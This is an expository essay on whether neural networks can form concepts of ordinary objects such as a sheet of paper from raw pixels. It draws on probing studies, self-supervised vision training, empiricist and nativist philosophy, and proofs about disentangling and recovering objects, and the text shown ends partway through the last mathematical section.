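# Whether neural networks form concepts of ordinary objects from raw sensory data

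## What it would take to have the concept of a sheet of paper

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the output is close to a target set by the designers. Such networks can name the things in a photograph, trace their outlines and estimate how far away they are. There is disagreement about whether they have concepts of ordinary objects, such as chairs, cups and sheets of paper, or may instead rely on patterns in images that merely tend to accompany those objects. The question is difficult partly because philosophers and psychologists do not agree on what it takes to have a concept.

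A person looking at a sheet of white paper on a wooden desk sees one thing lying on top of another. A network receives a photograph of the scene as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A common image size, 224 by 224 pixels, gives 150,528 numbers, and none of them marks where the paper stops and the desk begins. A patch of desk under a lamp may have higher values than a shaded corner of the sheet. If someone pushes the sheet a centimetre to the left, thousands of values change even though the sheet itself is unchanged. Such a grid is low-level input, the raw signal a system receives before anything has marked out objects in it.

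### Six abilities

A person who has the concept of a sheet of paper can do at least the following with the one on the desk:

- group its visible parts together and set them apart from the desk, even where a pen lies across the sheet and cuts it in two
- expect it to persist when someone slides a book over it
- recognise it after a crease, a tilt or a shadow has changed how it looks
- sort it with other sheets, lined or yellow or smaller, and keep it apart from napkins and white tiles
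- know what it is for, such as writing, printing and wrapping
- draw conclusions from all this, for instance that a draught will carry it off, or that there may be writing on the side facing the desk

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. The sensor in a printer's tray reliably detects whether paper is present, but it has none of the other abilities. A tracking program could follow a white shape across a video and predict where it will come out from behind a book, without being able to group it with other sheets. A good result on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others, and experiments usually test one at a time. Experiments on object binding, for example, test only the first ability, which is representing which parts of a scene belong to the same individual object.

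### Categories and concepts

*Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* (Altschul, Jensen and Terrace, 2017) describes the distinction psychologists usually draw between a category and a concept. A category is a set of things in the world that go together, such as all sheets of paper. A concept is the internal representation that a person or animal uses to categorise them. Reliable sorting does not by itself establish a concept, because a much simpler rule may produce the same result. The paper discusses an earlier experiment in which pigeons sorted photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. A bird that responded only to eyes could have picked out most of the cats. The equivalent rule for paper would be to respond to any pale four-sided shape.

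Theories of concepts differ on how much a concept requires beyond sorting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract meanings of the kind that the logician Gottlob Frege called senses. If concepts are abilities, the concept of a sheet of paper is something like the set of abilities listed above. If they are representations, those abilities are evidence for an inner state that explains them.

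The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes the second view and sets a demanding standard. In *Concepts* (2024), he treats a concept as a representation that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate conscious thought. Someone who can think that the cup is on the desk and that the sheet is white can also think that the sheet is on the cup. English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having representations of those sounds that they could use in deliberate thought, so Shea does not count this sorting as conceptual. He also separates the concept from the information a thinker stores with it, such as typical examples and what a thing is for.

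Applied strictly, this definition would turn every question about a vision network into a question about whether it consciously deliberates, which experiments on images can do little to answer. The question becomes testable if we define a concept more loosely, as whatever inside a person or system lets it pick out a category, keep track of the members and draw conclusions about them. This definition also allows for partial cases. *The end of radical concept nativism (2025)* argues that possessing a concept is a matter of degree, and proposes a measure of it from information theory. On that view, a network could have a good part of the concept of paper while lacking, say, any grasp of writing.

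### From pixels to embeddings

Most of the networks in this debate are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture already standard for text, directly to a sequence of image patches. The network first cuts the photograph into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide and high yields 196 patches. It then multiplies the 768 pixel values of each patch by a table of learned weights to produce an embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents that patch. The networks in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) used embeddings of 384 or 768 numbers. They also included one extra embedding, attached to no patch, to gather information from the whole image, so an image with 196 patches has 197 embeddings.

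At this stage a patch from the middle of the sheet is just a white square, and its embedding hardly differs from that of a patch of white wall. The network has to use context to tell them apart. The embeddings pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in the networks that Caron and colleagues used, and in each block an operation called self-attention updates every embedding with a weighted mixture of the others. By the last block, the embedding of the white square can reflect the sheet's edge some way off, the wood beyond it and the pen on top of the sheet.

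### Present, readable and used

People who say that such a network "represents" the sheet may mean different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word and finds that they emphasize different aspects of representation. Three of these aspects matter most for the sheet of paper.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the network's internal state depends statistically on whether there is a sheet of paper in the scene. Even the pixel grid satisfies this, since a person can tell from the photograph that paper is there. Baker and colleagues compare this to the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that needs a great deal of further processing before anything can act on it.

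A stronger claim is that the information can be read by simple means. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's embeddings while keeping the network frozen. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "paper" if the total exceeds a threshold. On raw pixels a linear probe for paper would do badly, because no pixel has a fixed relation to paper when the sheet can lie anywhere at any angle. If the same kind of probe does well on the final embeddings, the layers in between have made the information easier to read. This reasoning requires a simple probe. *Probing Classifiers (2021)* reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not itself use.

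Even a simple probe can score well by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. *Beyond Decodability (2026)* gives an example from language models, where a probe for grammatical categories may succeed by detecting which word is present, since particular words go with particular categories. Similarly, a probe trained to detect paper in photographs of offices could succeed by detecting desks.

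The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that the information has a causal effect on what the network does next. Information can be readable without having any such effect, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* points out, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to name categories, in which an object's pose was linearly readable from the middle layers but not from the input or output layers. In such a network, the tilt of the sheet could be readable halfway through and still make no difference to the answer "paper". To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by erasing from the embeddings whatever the probe relied on, and then check whether the output changes.

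A failed probe doesn't settle much either. The information may be there in another format, and the network's later layers can compute more than weighted sums. Whether information is readable always depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which is useful only to someone with the key.

### Four kinds of training

What ends up readable in an embedding depends heavily on the target of training. Four kinds of target recur in the research.

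The first is human labels. ImageNet-1k, for years the standard dataset, has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, according to *PASS (2021)*. The network outputs a score for each category, and training raises the score of the category that people assigned to the photograph. Caron and colleagues object that this reduces everything in an image to a single concept from a preset list. If the label for the desk photograph is "desk", the training target includes nothing about the paper.

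CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision (2021)*, learns from captions instead of labels. Its training set was 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. One network embeds the images and another embeds the texts. A batch of N images and N texts has N² possible pairings, of which N are real. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders (2023)* explains, training raises the similarity between the two embeddings in each real pair and lowers it in the N² − N false ones. The embeddings of two photographs of paper that look nothing alike will therefore become more similar if people describe the photographs in similar words.

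The other two kinds are self-supervised, meaning the targets come from the images themselves. DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, takes several crops of one photograph, two large and the rest small, and distorts them by shifting the colours or blurring. A "student" network processes all the crops, and a "teacher" network of the same design processes only the large ones. Each network assigns probabilities to a set of arbitrary, unnamed outputs. Training adjusts the student to minimise −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ and pₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, so the method also adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent any one from dominating and the probabilities from evening out. A crop showing one corner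 of the sheet therefore has to produce much the same output as a crop showing the whole desktop.

A masked autoencoder is trained to fill in missing pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75% of each image's patches at random, passed the rest through the main network, and had a small second network predict the missing pixel values. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values on the hidden patches. Most of the image has to be hidden because a network can fill in a few missing squares of white paper by copying their neighbours. As He and colleagues hid more of the image, the accuracy of a linear probe for ImageNet's categories rose from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5%.

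With DINO, Caron and colleagues reached 78.2% on the same kind of test using a smaller network. Both groups trained their networks on ImageNet's photographs without the labels, then used the labels only to train and score the probe. Matching crops therefore seems to make human categories easier to read from the network than filling in pixels does. The masked autoencoder reached 84.9% when He and colleagues then trained the whole network with labels, but this is weaker evidence than it appears of what the network had learned beforehand. The same architecture reached 82.5% from labels alone, though it needed four times as many passes through the data.

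### What "from low-level input alone" excludes

Labels and captions supply human categories, so a network trained on either cannot show that those categories can be recovered from pixels alone. The same is true of a network trained on outlines that people drew around objects, or on the outputs of another network trained in any of these ways. CLIP and classifiers trained on human labels are therefore useful for comparison but not as direct evidence.

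Self-supervised networks pass this test, but people still influenced their training. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the distortions in methods like DINO carry human assumptions, because people choose which changes a network should ignore. Ignoring colour shifts makes sense for recognising paper, which may be white or yellow, but not for telling ripe fruit from unripe. Predicting pixels requires fewer such decisions, and Yang and colleagues think it leaves people to decide only which pictures to take.

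*Corner Cases (2025)* notes that photographers tend to put whatever interests them in the centre of the frame. *OOWL500 (2021)* adds that people upload the pictures they consider "good", which leaves unpopular views scarce. Few people post a photograph of a sheet of paper from the edge, for example. Centring the object probably helps DINO in particular, because when one object fills the middle of a picture, most crops contain part of it, so matching the crops comes close to matching views of that object.

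The choice of dataset also introduces human categories. ImageNet's pictures came from search engines, as *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) records, and crowd workers then annotated them. Without the labels, the dataset still holds an average of about 1,280 pictures for each of 1,000 categories that people picked. Larger datasets can inherit that selection. To train DINOv2, a successor to DINO, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues started with 1.2 billion web images (*DINOv2*, 2023). They kept those most similar to the images in ImageNet and other curated collections, which gave them a training set of 142 million. They used no labels or captions to select the images, but the result still reflects datasets that people had organised by category.

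*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of selection matters by training the same network on differently prepared data, drawing on about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. A linear probe for ImageNet's categories reached 84.8% with the raw pool and 87.2% with the full mixture, which included ImageNet's own images. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species, the figures were 70.1% and 87.0%. Curation therefore matters much more for fine distinctions than for broad object categories. However, the comparison does not remove the effect of photographers' choices, since people took and chose to post every picture in the raw pool.

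Even light filtering can affect how many images of a particular object a network is trained on. Yang and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder on 2 billion web images with as little curation as they could manage. They found that product pictures and text-heavy images such as documents dominated the raw collection, and they reduced the share of both. The network's exposure to sheets of paper therefore depended partly on an engineering decision. Human influence on training data is a matter of degree, and it is smallest in experiments that use footage from cameras on infants' heads or the views available to a newborn animal, because nobody composes those images.

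## Philosophical arguments about whether perception can supply object concepts

Sensory input alone might not be enough to give a network the concept of a sheet of paper, even if nobody composed the images it learns from. Empiricist philosophers think concepts come from experience, while nativists think a learner must already have some concepts, or machinery specialised for them, before it can learn from experience. Both sides now accept that a mind needs some built-in capacities, such as memory and attention, to learn anything. They disagree about whether general-purpose learning is enough, and several of the old arguments apply directly to a network that receives only pixels.

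### Locke's triangle

John Locke argued in 1690 that the mind starts with ideas of particular things and gradually forms general ones. On the usual reading, someone who has seen many sheets of paper leaves out whatever differs between them and keeps what they share. Locke saw a difficulty with the general idea of a triangle, which can't be equilateral or scalene because it has to cover both kinds. He concluded that it must be "all and none of these at once". The general idea of a sheet would likewise have to be both white and yellow, both flat and creased, or none of these.

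George Berkeley mocked the passage. He asked whether two children really cannot chatter about their sugar-plums until they have tacked together countless inconsistencies. The objection that he and David Hume raised runs roughly as follows:

1. An idea of a sheet is an image, copied from things the person has seen.
2. Any image of a sheet shows it with some definite shape, colour and tilt.
3. A general idea of a sheet would have to show no definite shape, colour or tilt, or several incompatible ones together.
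4. No image can do that, so nobody has a general idea of a sheet.

Berkeley and Hume thought people reason with particular images. Someone thinking about paper pictures one sheet of paper, or a series of them, and lets it stand for all the others while ignoring its size and colour. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that this leaves unexplained how the thinker tells which aspects of the example matter and how they call up a varied enough set of examples. A person who pictures only white sheets may conclude that all paper is white. Hume attributed the selection to a kind of magical faculty in the soul that nobody could explain, which is the source of Buckner's title.

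The objection rests on the doubtful assumption that ideas are images. A representation need not have the properties of what it represents. A linear probe can classify both a creased yellow sheet and a flat white one as paper, although the probe itself is neither creased nor yellow. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars makes the related point that someone can believe an obelisk is tall without believing it is any particular number of feet tall. He also traces Locke's contradiction to the assumption that complex ideas combine simpler ones only with "and". If "or" is allowed, the idea of a triangle becomes the idea of something scalene or isosceles, which is consistent. This works less well for paper, because there is no end to the ways a sheet can look.

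Berkeley and Hume showed that a general idea cannot be a picture, but they did not show that there are no general ideas. They were right that Locke had not explained how a learner finds out which features to leave out. To leave out colour and keep shape, a learner must already represent the two separately, and a grid of pixel values does not separate them.

### Sellars and the necktie shop

Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about general ideas, but all three assumed that a person who has a sensation of a specific shade is thereby aware of that shade. In 1956, Sellars called assumptions of this kind the Myth of the Given. McDowell (2019) stresses in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?* that Sellars targeted only the traditional version of empiricism, in which experience yields knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge.

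Sellars imagines John, a necktie seller who has only ever seen things in normal light. When electric lighting arrives in his shop, John tells a customer that a tie is green, but the customer takes him outside and he sees that it is blue. Back in the shop, John learns to say that the tie "looks green". Sellars thinks John is then reporting an experience that involves the claim that the tie is green, while declining to endorse that claim. John would be endorsing it if he said that he *saw* the tie was green. Sellars rejects the view that "looks green" reports something simpler and safer than a fact about the tie.

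For a white sheet under a coloured lamp, the argument becomes:

1. To judge that the sheet looks white is to have an experience involving the claim that it is white, without endorsing that claim.
2. Only someone with the concept of being white can do this.
3. Having that concept includes knowing in which conditions a thing's colour can be told by looking.
4. Knowing this takes further concepts, of light, of physical objects and of other colours.
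5. So nobody gets the concept of white from sensations of white alone, and concepts of this kind do not arrive one at a time.

This seems to make learning impossible, because a child would need the other concepts before acquiring any one of them. Sellars replies that a child can pick up habits of response piecemeal over a long period, and that these become concepts only when enough of them are in place together. This requirement is no obstacle to a neural network, because training adjusts all its weights at once and can develop responses to whiteness, shadow and lamplight together. Training on pixels also encourages this, since a network that must group a shaded corner with the rest of the sheet benefits from taking the lighting into account.

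The requirement to know the conditions is harder for a network to meet. Sellars rejects the proposal that someone has the concept of green if they reliably say "this is green" when looking at green things in normal light. He calls this the "thermometer view", a label he takes from another philosopher. The sensor in a printer's tray is reliable in this way too. Sellars argues that for a report to express knowledge, the speaker must also know that such reports are reliable signs of green things and be able to give reasons for thinking so. He explicitly denies that practical know-how is enough.

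This standard excludes infants as well as every network trained only on images. Sellars held that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". Yet infants too young to talk appear to expect a hidden object to go on existing, and monkeys can sort photographs of things they cannot name. Even if these abilities fall short of knowledge that the infant or monkey can justify, they may still amount to part of a concept in the looser sense. Sellars also claimed that a response counts as applying a concept only if it connects with other things the system can represent. This claim is more useful here because researchers can test for such connections even in a system that cannot argue.

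### Physical objects as posits

W. V. Quine also rejected the idea that experience supports beliefs one by one, but he asked a different question: why people believe in physical objects at all. Buckner takes up his description of the starting point, the stimulation of sensory receptors by "certain patterns of irradiation in assorted frequencies". A network's pixel grid is a fair stand-in for that. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that physical objects are posits, things people assume to exist because the assumption brings order to experience. His reasoning was roughly this:

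1. All evidence about the world comes from sensory stimulation.
2. No statement about a sheet of paper is equivalent to any statement about stimulation, because a person can always hold on to it by revising other beliefs.
3. Talk of lasting physical objects nonetheless makes experience much simpler to organise and predict.
4. So people are justified in believing in sheets of paper by how well the whole scheme works, and not because they have built the idea out of sensations.

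Quine compared physical objects to Homer's gods. He thought both were posits for organizing experience, and that physical objects served this purpose better. He still believed in physical objects and thought it a scientific error to believe otherwise.

If this is right, a system can arrive at objects without finding them in its input, because representing objects improves its predictions. The single description "the same sheet, one centimetre over" covers nearly all of the pixel changes that a small push causes. A network trained to predict video would therefore predict better if it represented something like that.

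Quine's later book *Word and Object* (1960) suggests a limit to this argument. In it, he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist cannot tell from this alone whether the word means rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. Similarly, a network could predict well by positing edges that move together, or a patch of pale surface, instead of a sheet. Good prediction gives a system a reason to posit something, but a further argument is needed to show that it will posit the same things people do.

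### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that the whole idea of learning a concept was confused. *The end of radical concept nativism* distinguishes versions of his argument from 1975, 1981 and 2008. Their common core is this:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what falls under it and testing them against evidence.
2. To learn the concept of a sheet, a learner must at some point test the correct hypothesis, that sheets are the things with such-and-such a character.
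3. That hypothesis already contains something equivalent to the concept of a sheet.
4. So a learner who can test it already has the concept and has not learned it.

In 1981 Fodor rejected the obvious reply that the learner could build the hypothesis out of simpler concepts, such as "thin", "flat" and "flexible". He argued that hardly any everyday concept has a definition of this kind, as decades of failed attempts suggested. Typical examples can't replace definitions, because they don't combine properly. For instance, combining a typical brown thing with a typical cow does not produce the typical brown cow. It would follow that nearly every concept with a one-word name is innate, famously including the concept of a carburettor. Fodor remarked in the same essay, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he no longer needed the claim about definitions. He argued that even "green or triangular" could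 not be learned, because anyone testing that hypothesis can already think of something as green or triangular.

Fodor's argument also applies to neural networks. A network's design determines which functions it could compute under any setting of its weights, and training only selects one of those settings. In his terms, training selects an option the network had from the beginning.

Whether a network had the concept of paper before training depends on what "had" means. An untrained network has random weights and cannot tell paper from anything else, even if different weights would let it. If having a concept only means being able to develop it, then nativism is true of every learner. The psychologist Susan Carey calls concept possession in this sense "unproblematic, but empty", since no empiricist would deny it. If having a concept means being able to use it, the untrained network lacks the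 concept of paper but may gain it through training.

The claim that all learning is hypothesis testing is also doubtful. Animals can learn to avoid a food through conditioning, without framing any hypothesis about it. Training a network may be similar, since the network never represents the alternatives it rejects. A defender of Fodor can reply that adjusting weights to fit data is a form of hypothesis testing. But if hypotheses can include things the learner cannot think, it no longer follows that the learner had the concept beforehand.

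Fodor's final position allows more perceptual learning than is commonly supposed. In 2008 he accepted that people learn a stereotype of a category by induction from examples, and proposed that an automatic process in the brain then turns the stereotype into a concept. On that account, a network might well learn the stereotype of a sheet from photographs, but it would lack the second step, which Fodor described in very little detail.

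### Carey's bootstrapping

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey accepts part of the nativist case. She argues that infants begin with core cognition, a small set of innate systems for representing things such as objects, agents and number, but she denies that all later concepts are innate. Children can acquire new ones by a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, and her main example is counting.

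A child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds with an order but little meaning. The child also has innate ways of representing very small sets of things, and gradually matches the first few words to them. The crucial step is drawing an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one thing to a set. If the child extends this analogy to the whole list, "seven" comes to stand for an exact number, which none of the child's innate systems could represent.

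The philosopher Georges Rey objects that the analogy could not have led the child to the number unless the child could already express it. He grants that bootstrapping increases what a child can actually think, but denies that it increases what the child's system of representation could express in principle. The question about networks turns on the increase in what a learner can actually think. *The end of radical concept nativism* argues that a more practical difficulty is that Carey does not specify which analogies a learner can consider, which makes it hard to tell how much the account builds in from the start.

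Carey argues that people can learn new concepts, but her account gives little support to the idea that they can learn the concept of an object from raw input. On her view, infants start with a representation of objects, and later learning draws on it. Bootstrapping, the process by which she thinks people learn new concepts, also uses words as placeholders, and self-supervised image networks have no words. A network that came to represent objects from pixels alone would therefore be doing something Carey's theory doesn't require of children.

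### How much information is missing

*The end of radical concept nativism* draws on computer science to dispute Fodor's assumption that a new concept must increase what a mind could in principle express. Some very simple systems can carry out every possible computation. One of them, Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for changing them. The paper argues that human minds have this universal capacity too, since people can learn to use and reason about such systems. If so, learning cannot add to what people can express in principle and must consist of something else.

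In practice memory is limited, so learning can still make new thoughts available. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time. It can't form a concept that takes six. But if it groups the six symbols into two chunks of three and names each chunk, it can form the concept by combining the two names.

The paper also disputes the inference that a concept without a definition has no parts. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. Similarly, the concept of a dog could have internal structure without being made of other concepts. Its parts could be simple computations that mean nothing separately. This fits neural networks well, because no single weight in a vision network means "flat" or "thin", yet many weights together might pick out sheets of paper.

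Finally, the paper gives its measure of partial possession:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is how much of it the learner still has to take from its surroundings to represent c. The paper gives the example of a word processor that has to produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, almost all of that has to come from the typist. If the program has nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the typist only needs to supply their order, which takes about 57 bits because there are 19! possible orders. For a program with a button for each of the book's 4,850 sentences, the paper gives 36,316 bits, but this appears to have been calculated with a natural logarithm. The figure in bits is about 52,400, so the program already holds roughly 91% of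 the information, not the 94% the paper reports.

One could roughly apply the measure to a vision network by counting how many labelled photographs a probe needs before it reliably picks out paper. If the network has random weights, nearly all the information would have to come from the labels. If the network is self-supervised and the probe needs only a few examples, training on unlabelled images has supplied most of the rest. On this view, even the gradual shift in belief that Fodor refused to call concept learning would count as partial learning, because it makes the right representation easier to select.

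This makes Fodor's conclusion much less threatening, partly by changing what possession means. The paper says that it aims more to propose better notions of innateness and possession than to refute a premise. The measure also has an important gap, since it doesn't require understanding. A program with a single button for the whole of *The Hobbit* would count as possessing the text almost completely, even though it understands none of it. Similarly, a network could need very little further information to pick out paper and still draw no conclusions about it.

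### Transformational abstraction

None of these replies explains how a learner gets from pixels to something general. Buckner argues that deep convolutional neural networks, the standard image networks when he wrote in 2018, do this through a process he calls transformational abstraction. These networks alternate between filtering, which detects a particular arrangement of values wherever it occurs, and pooling, which keeps the strongest response from several neighbouring places so that small differences in position don't matter.

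In a simplified example, a row of seven pixels crosses the left edge of a sheet of paper, with a brightness of 0.2 for desk and 0.9 for paper. A filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and sets any negative result to zero. Pooling then keeps the largest value in each group of three results.

| Position of the sheet | Pixels | After filtering | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0 |
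| One pixel left | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0 |
| One pixel right | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0, 0.7 |

Moving the sheet to the left doesn't change the pooled result, but moving it to the right does because the edge crosses into the next group. One round of pooling therefore cancels the effect of only some small shifts.

A second round can use the outputs of the first. Suppose another filter has detected the top edge of the sheet in the same way. A new filter adds the pooled responses for the left and top edges in the same area and subtracts 1. Where both edges are present, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Where only one is present, the result is negative and becomes zero. This filter responds to the sheet's top left corner but not to either edge alone. If pooling again combines three neighbouring outputs, each result covers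 nine of the original positions along the row, so the output can stay the same even after the shift to the right that changed it before.

Tilting the sheet activates filters for edges at other angles. A network can pool over those filters too, so that a corner produces a similar response whether or not the sheet is tilted. In a real network, training sets the filters' weights, and many more layers follow.

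Buckner describes the overall effect geometrically. Each image is a point in a space where similar images lie close together. At the pixel level, a sheet of paper seen from above may lie closer to a white tile than to the same sheet seen at an angle. Successive layers rearrange the points until different views of paper lie near each other and a flat boundary can separate them from everything else. Linear probes test for this kind of boundary.

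### How far this answers Berkeley, Hume and Sellars

Buckner makes a good case against Berkeley and Hume that a general representation need not be a contradictory picture. The region of a network's representational space that contains sheets of paper includes both white and yellow ones, but the region itself is neither white nor yellow. He suggests that this is what Locke was struggling to describe. Berkeley's point about images still holds, because a person could not picture the region, but he was wrong if he thought that this ruled out general ideas.

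The answer to Hume's problem of how a mind calls up suitable examples of a category is less complete. Buckner proposes running the transformations in reverse, from a point in the region for paper back to an image of a particular sheet. He cites a network that generated new chairs and varied their position, size, rotation and colour. But pooling discards details that this reversal needs, so engineers have to supply likely values or train extra layers to fill them in. The chair network shows that a mechanism can produce varied examples, but not that a network trained only to recognise chairs could do so without such help.

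The sheet example also shows a limit of the theory. A white tile with the same edges would produce exactly the same numbers after both rounds. To tell paper from tile, later layers have to keep some differences and discard others, and filtering and pooling do not determine which. Buckner therefore defines abstraction relative to a set of classification tasks. A representation is more abstract if it tolerates more of the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. In most of the networks he discusses, human labels define the tasks. He recognises that this is a problem and mentions video prediction as one alternative.

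DINO trains without labels, but its designers partly decided what it would ignore when they chose how to distort its training images. Vision transformers such as DINO's lack the built-in alternation of filtering and pooling that Buckner describes. If they reach similar results without it, his broader idea of rearranging the space of images is more important than that particular mechanism.

There is also evidence that the rearranged space can differ from a person's. Buckner discusses a network that classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, the network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner argues that such images would hardly ever occur naturally, and so matter little to a general explanation of how mammals recognise things. That may be fair for his purpose, but the images are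 still relevant to whether a network has picked out the same category as people do, because a network and a person can agree on every ordinary photograph while relying on different properties.

Buckner says that he is explaining how systems form category representations, not concepts with shared standards of correctness, so he does not claim to have met Sellars's standard. On Sellars's view, a network that uses filtering and pooling is like a much better thermometer. It responds to paper across many changes of position and lighting, but this alone does not connect "paper" with "tears easily" or "may have writing on the back".

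Some of those connections could still arise in a network without language, if its training made them useful. A network that predicts video might predict that a draught will lift a sheet of paper but not a tile of the same size and colour. If erasing whatever distinguishes paper from tile in the network's embeddings changed that prediction, the network would be using the category to draw a conclusion. It still could not give a reason for the conclusion, and Sellars required that it be able to.

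## Mathematical arguments about what can be recovered from raw data

Quine's linguist could not tell whether "gavagai" meant rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because both fitted everything the speaker did. Machine-learning researchers have similarly proved that two different accounts of what produced a dataset, such as a set of images, can fit it equally well, however large it is. Other proofs show that only one account fits under certain assumptions about the world, so it matters a great deal whether scenes like the one on the desk satisfy those assumptions.

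### Why data alone are not enough

The proof assumes that a few underlying factors, such as a sheet's position and tilt, determine an image's pixels. A network's representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary unlabelled data. Two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same probability distribution, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones.

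The case of two factors shows why. Let z₁ be the sheet's horizontal position and z₂ its tilt, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose they are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin, so turning the axes makes no difference to it. Turning them by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

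u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² equals z₁² + z₂², the new factors are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes position with tilt. For example, a sheet with average tilt, one standard deviation to the right, has z = (1, 0) and u ≈ (0.71, −0.71). Sliding it further changes both u₁ and u₂.

Two different worlds could produce the same photographs with the same frequencies. In the first, position and tilt are the real factors, and some process produces a photograph from them. In the second, u₁ and u₂ are the real factors, and the process first turns the axes back and then does exactly what it does in the first world. A learner that has only the photographs has no basis for preferring position and tilt to u₁ and u₂. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that an infinite supply of photographs would not help.

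The example uses a bell curve for simplicity, but the theorem also covers other smooth distributions. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes, and then undo the stretching. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold when they are not.

Mixing the factors loses no information. In the example, z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which is a weighted sum of the kind a linear probe computes. A probe can therefore easily read the sheet's position from the mixed representation, even though no single number in it stands for position. A linear probe could fail on a more tangled mixture, so the theorem shows that readable features aren't guaranteed, but not that they are unlikely in practice.

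Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven datasets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and cars. Each network compressed an image to ten numbers and then reconstructed it, with an added penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels. They concluded that success requires the learner to favour some solutions over others and the world to have the structure that the learner favours.

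### Assumptions that single out objects

A photograph of a desk has structure that arbitrary data lack, because it shows separate things and most of its pixels show only one of them. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that this kind of structure can be enough to recover objects without labels. They describe each object in a scene by its own group of numbers, which they call a slot. A function f turns all the slots together into pixels, and it is smooth and reversible, so different descriptions always give different images. They make two assumptions about f:

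- Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one object. A small change to the sheet's numbers and a small change to the pen's never affect the same pixel.
- Irreducibility means that no object's pixels divide into two independent parts.

To define independence, Brady and colleagues use the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each number. The rank of this table is the number of separate ways in which the pixels can change. Two parts of an image are independent if

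rank(both parts together) = rank(first part) + rank(second part)

Suppose four numbers describe a sheet of paper: two for its position, one for its tilt and one for its brightness. The left half can change in four separate ways, and so can the right half. But the halves move and brighten together, so the whole sheet can also change in only four ways (its rank is 4), rather than the eight it would have if the halves were independent. If the same holds for every other way of dividing its pixels in two, the sheet counts as one object.

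If someone tears the sheet in two and the pieces can move separately, together they have rank 8, which is 4 + 4, so they count as two objects. A pen lying across an intact sheet also leaves two visible pieces, but these still move together, and the definition treats them as one thing, as a person would. The definition depends on how the pixels could change, which a single photograph may not reveal. Torn halves pushed carefully back together look like an intact sheet with a fine line across it. A learner could discover that there are two pieces only from images in which they are apart.

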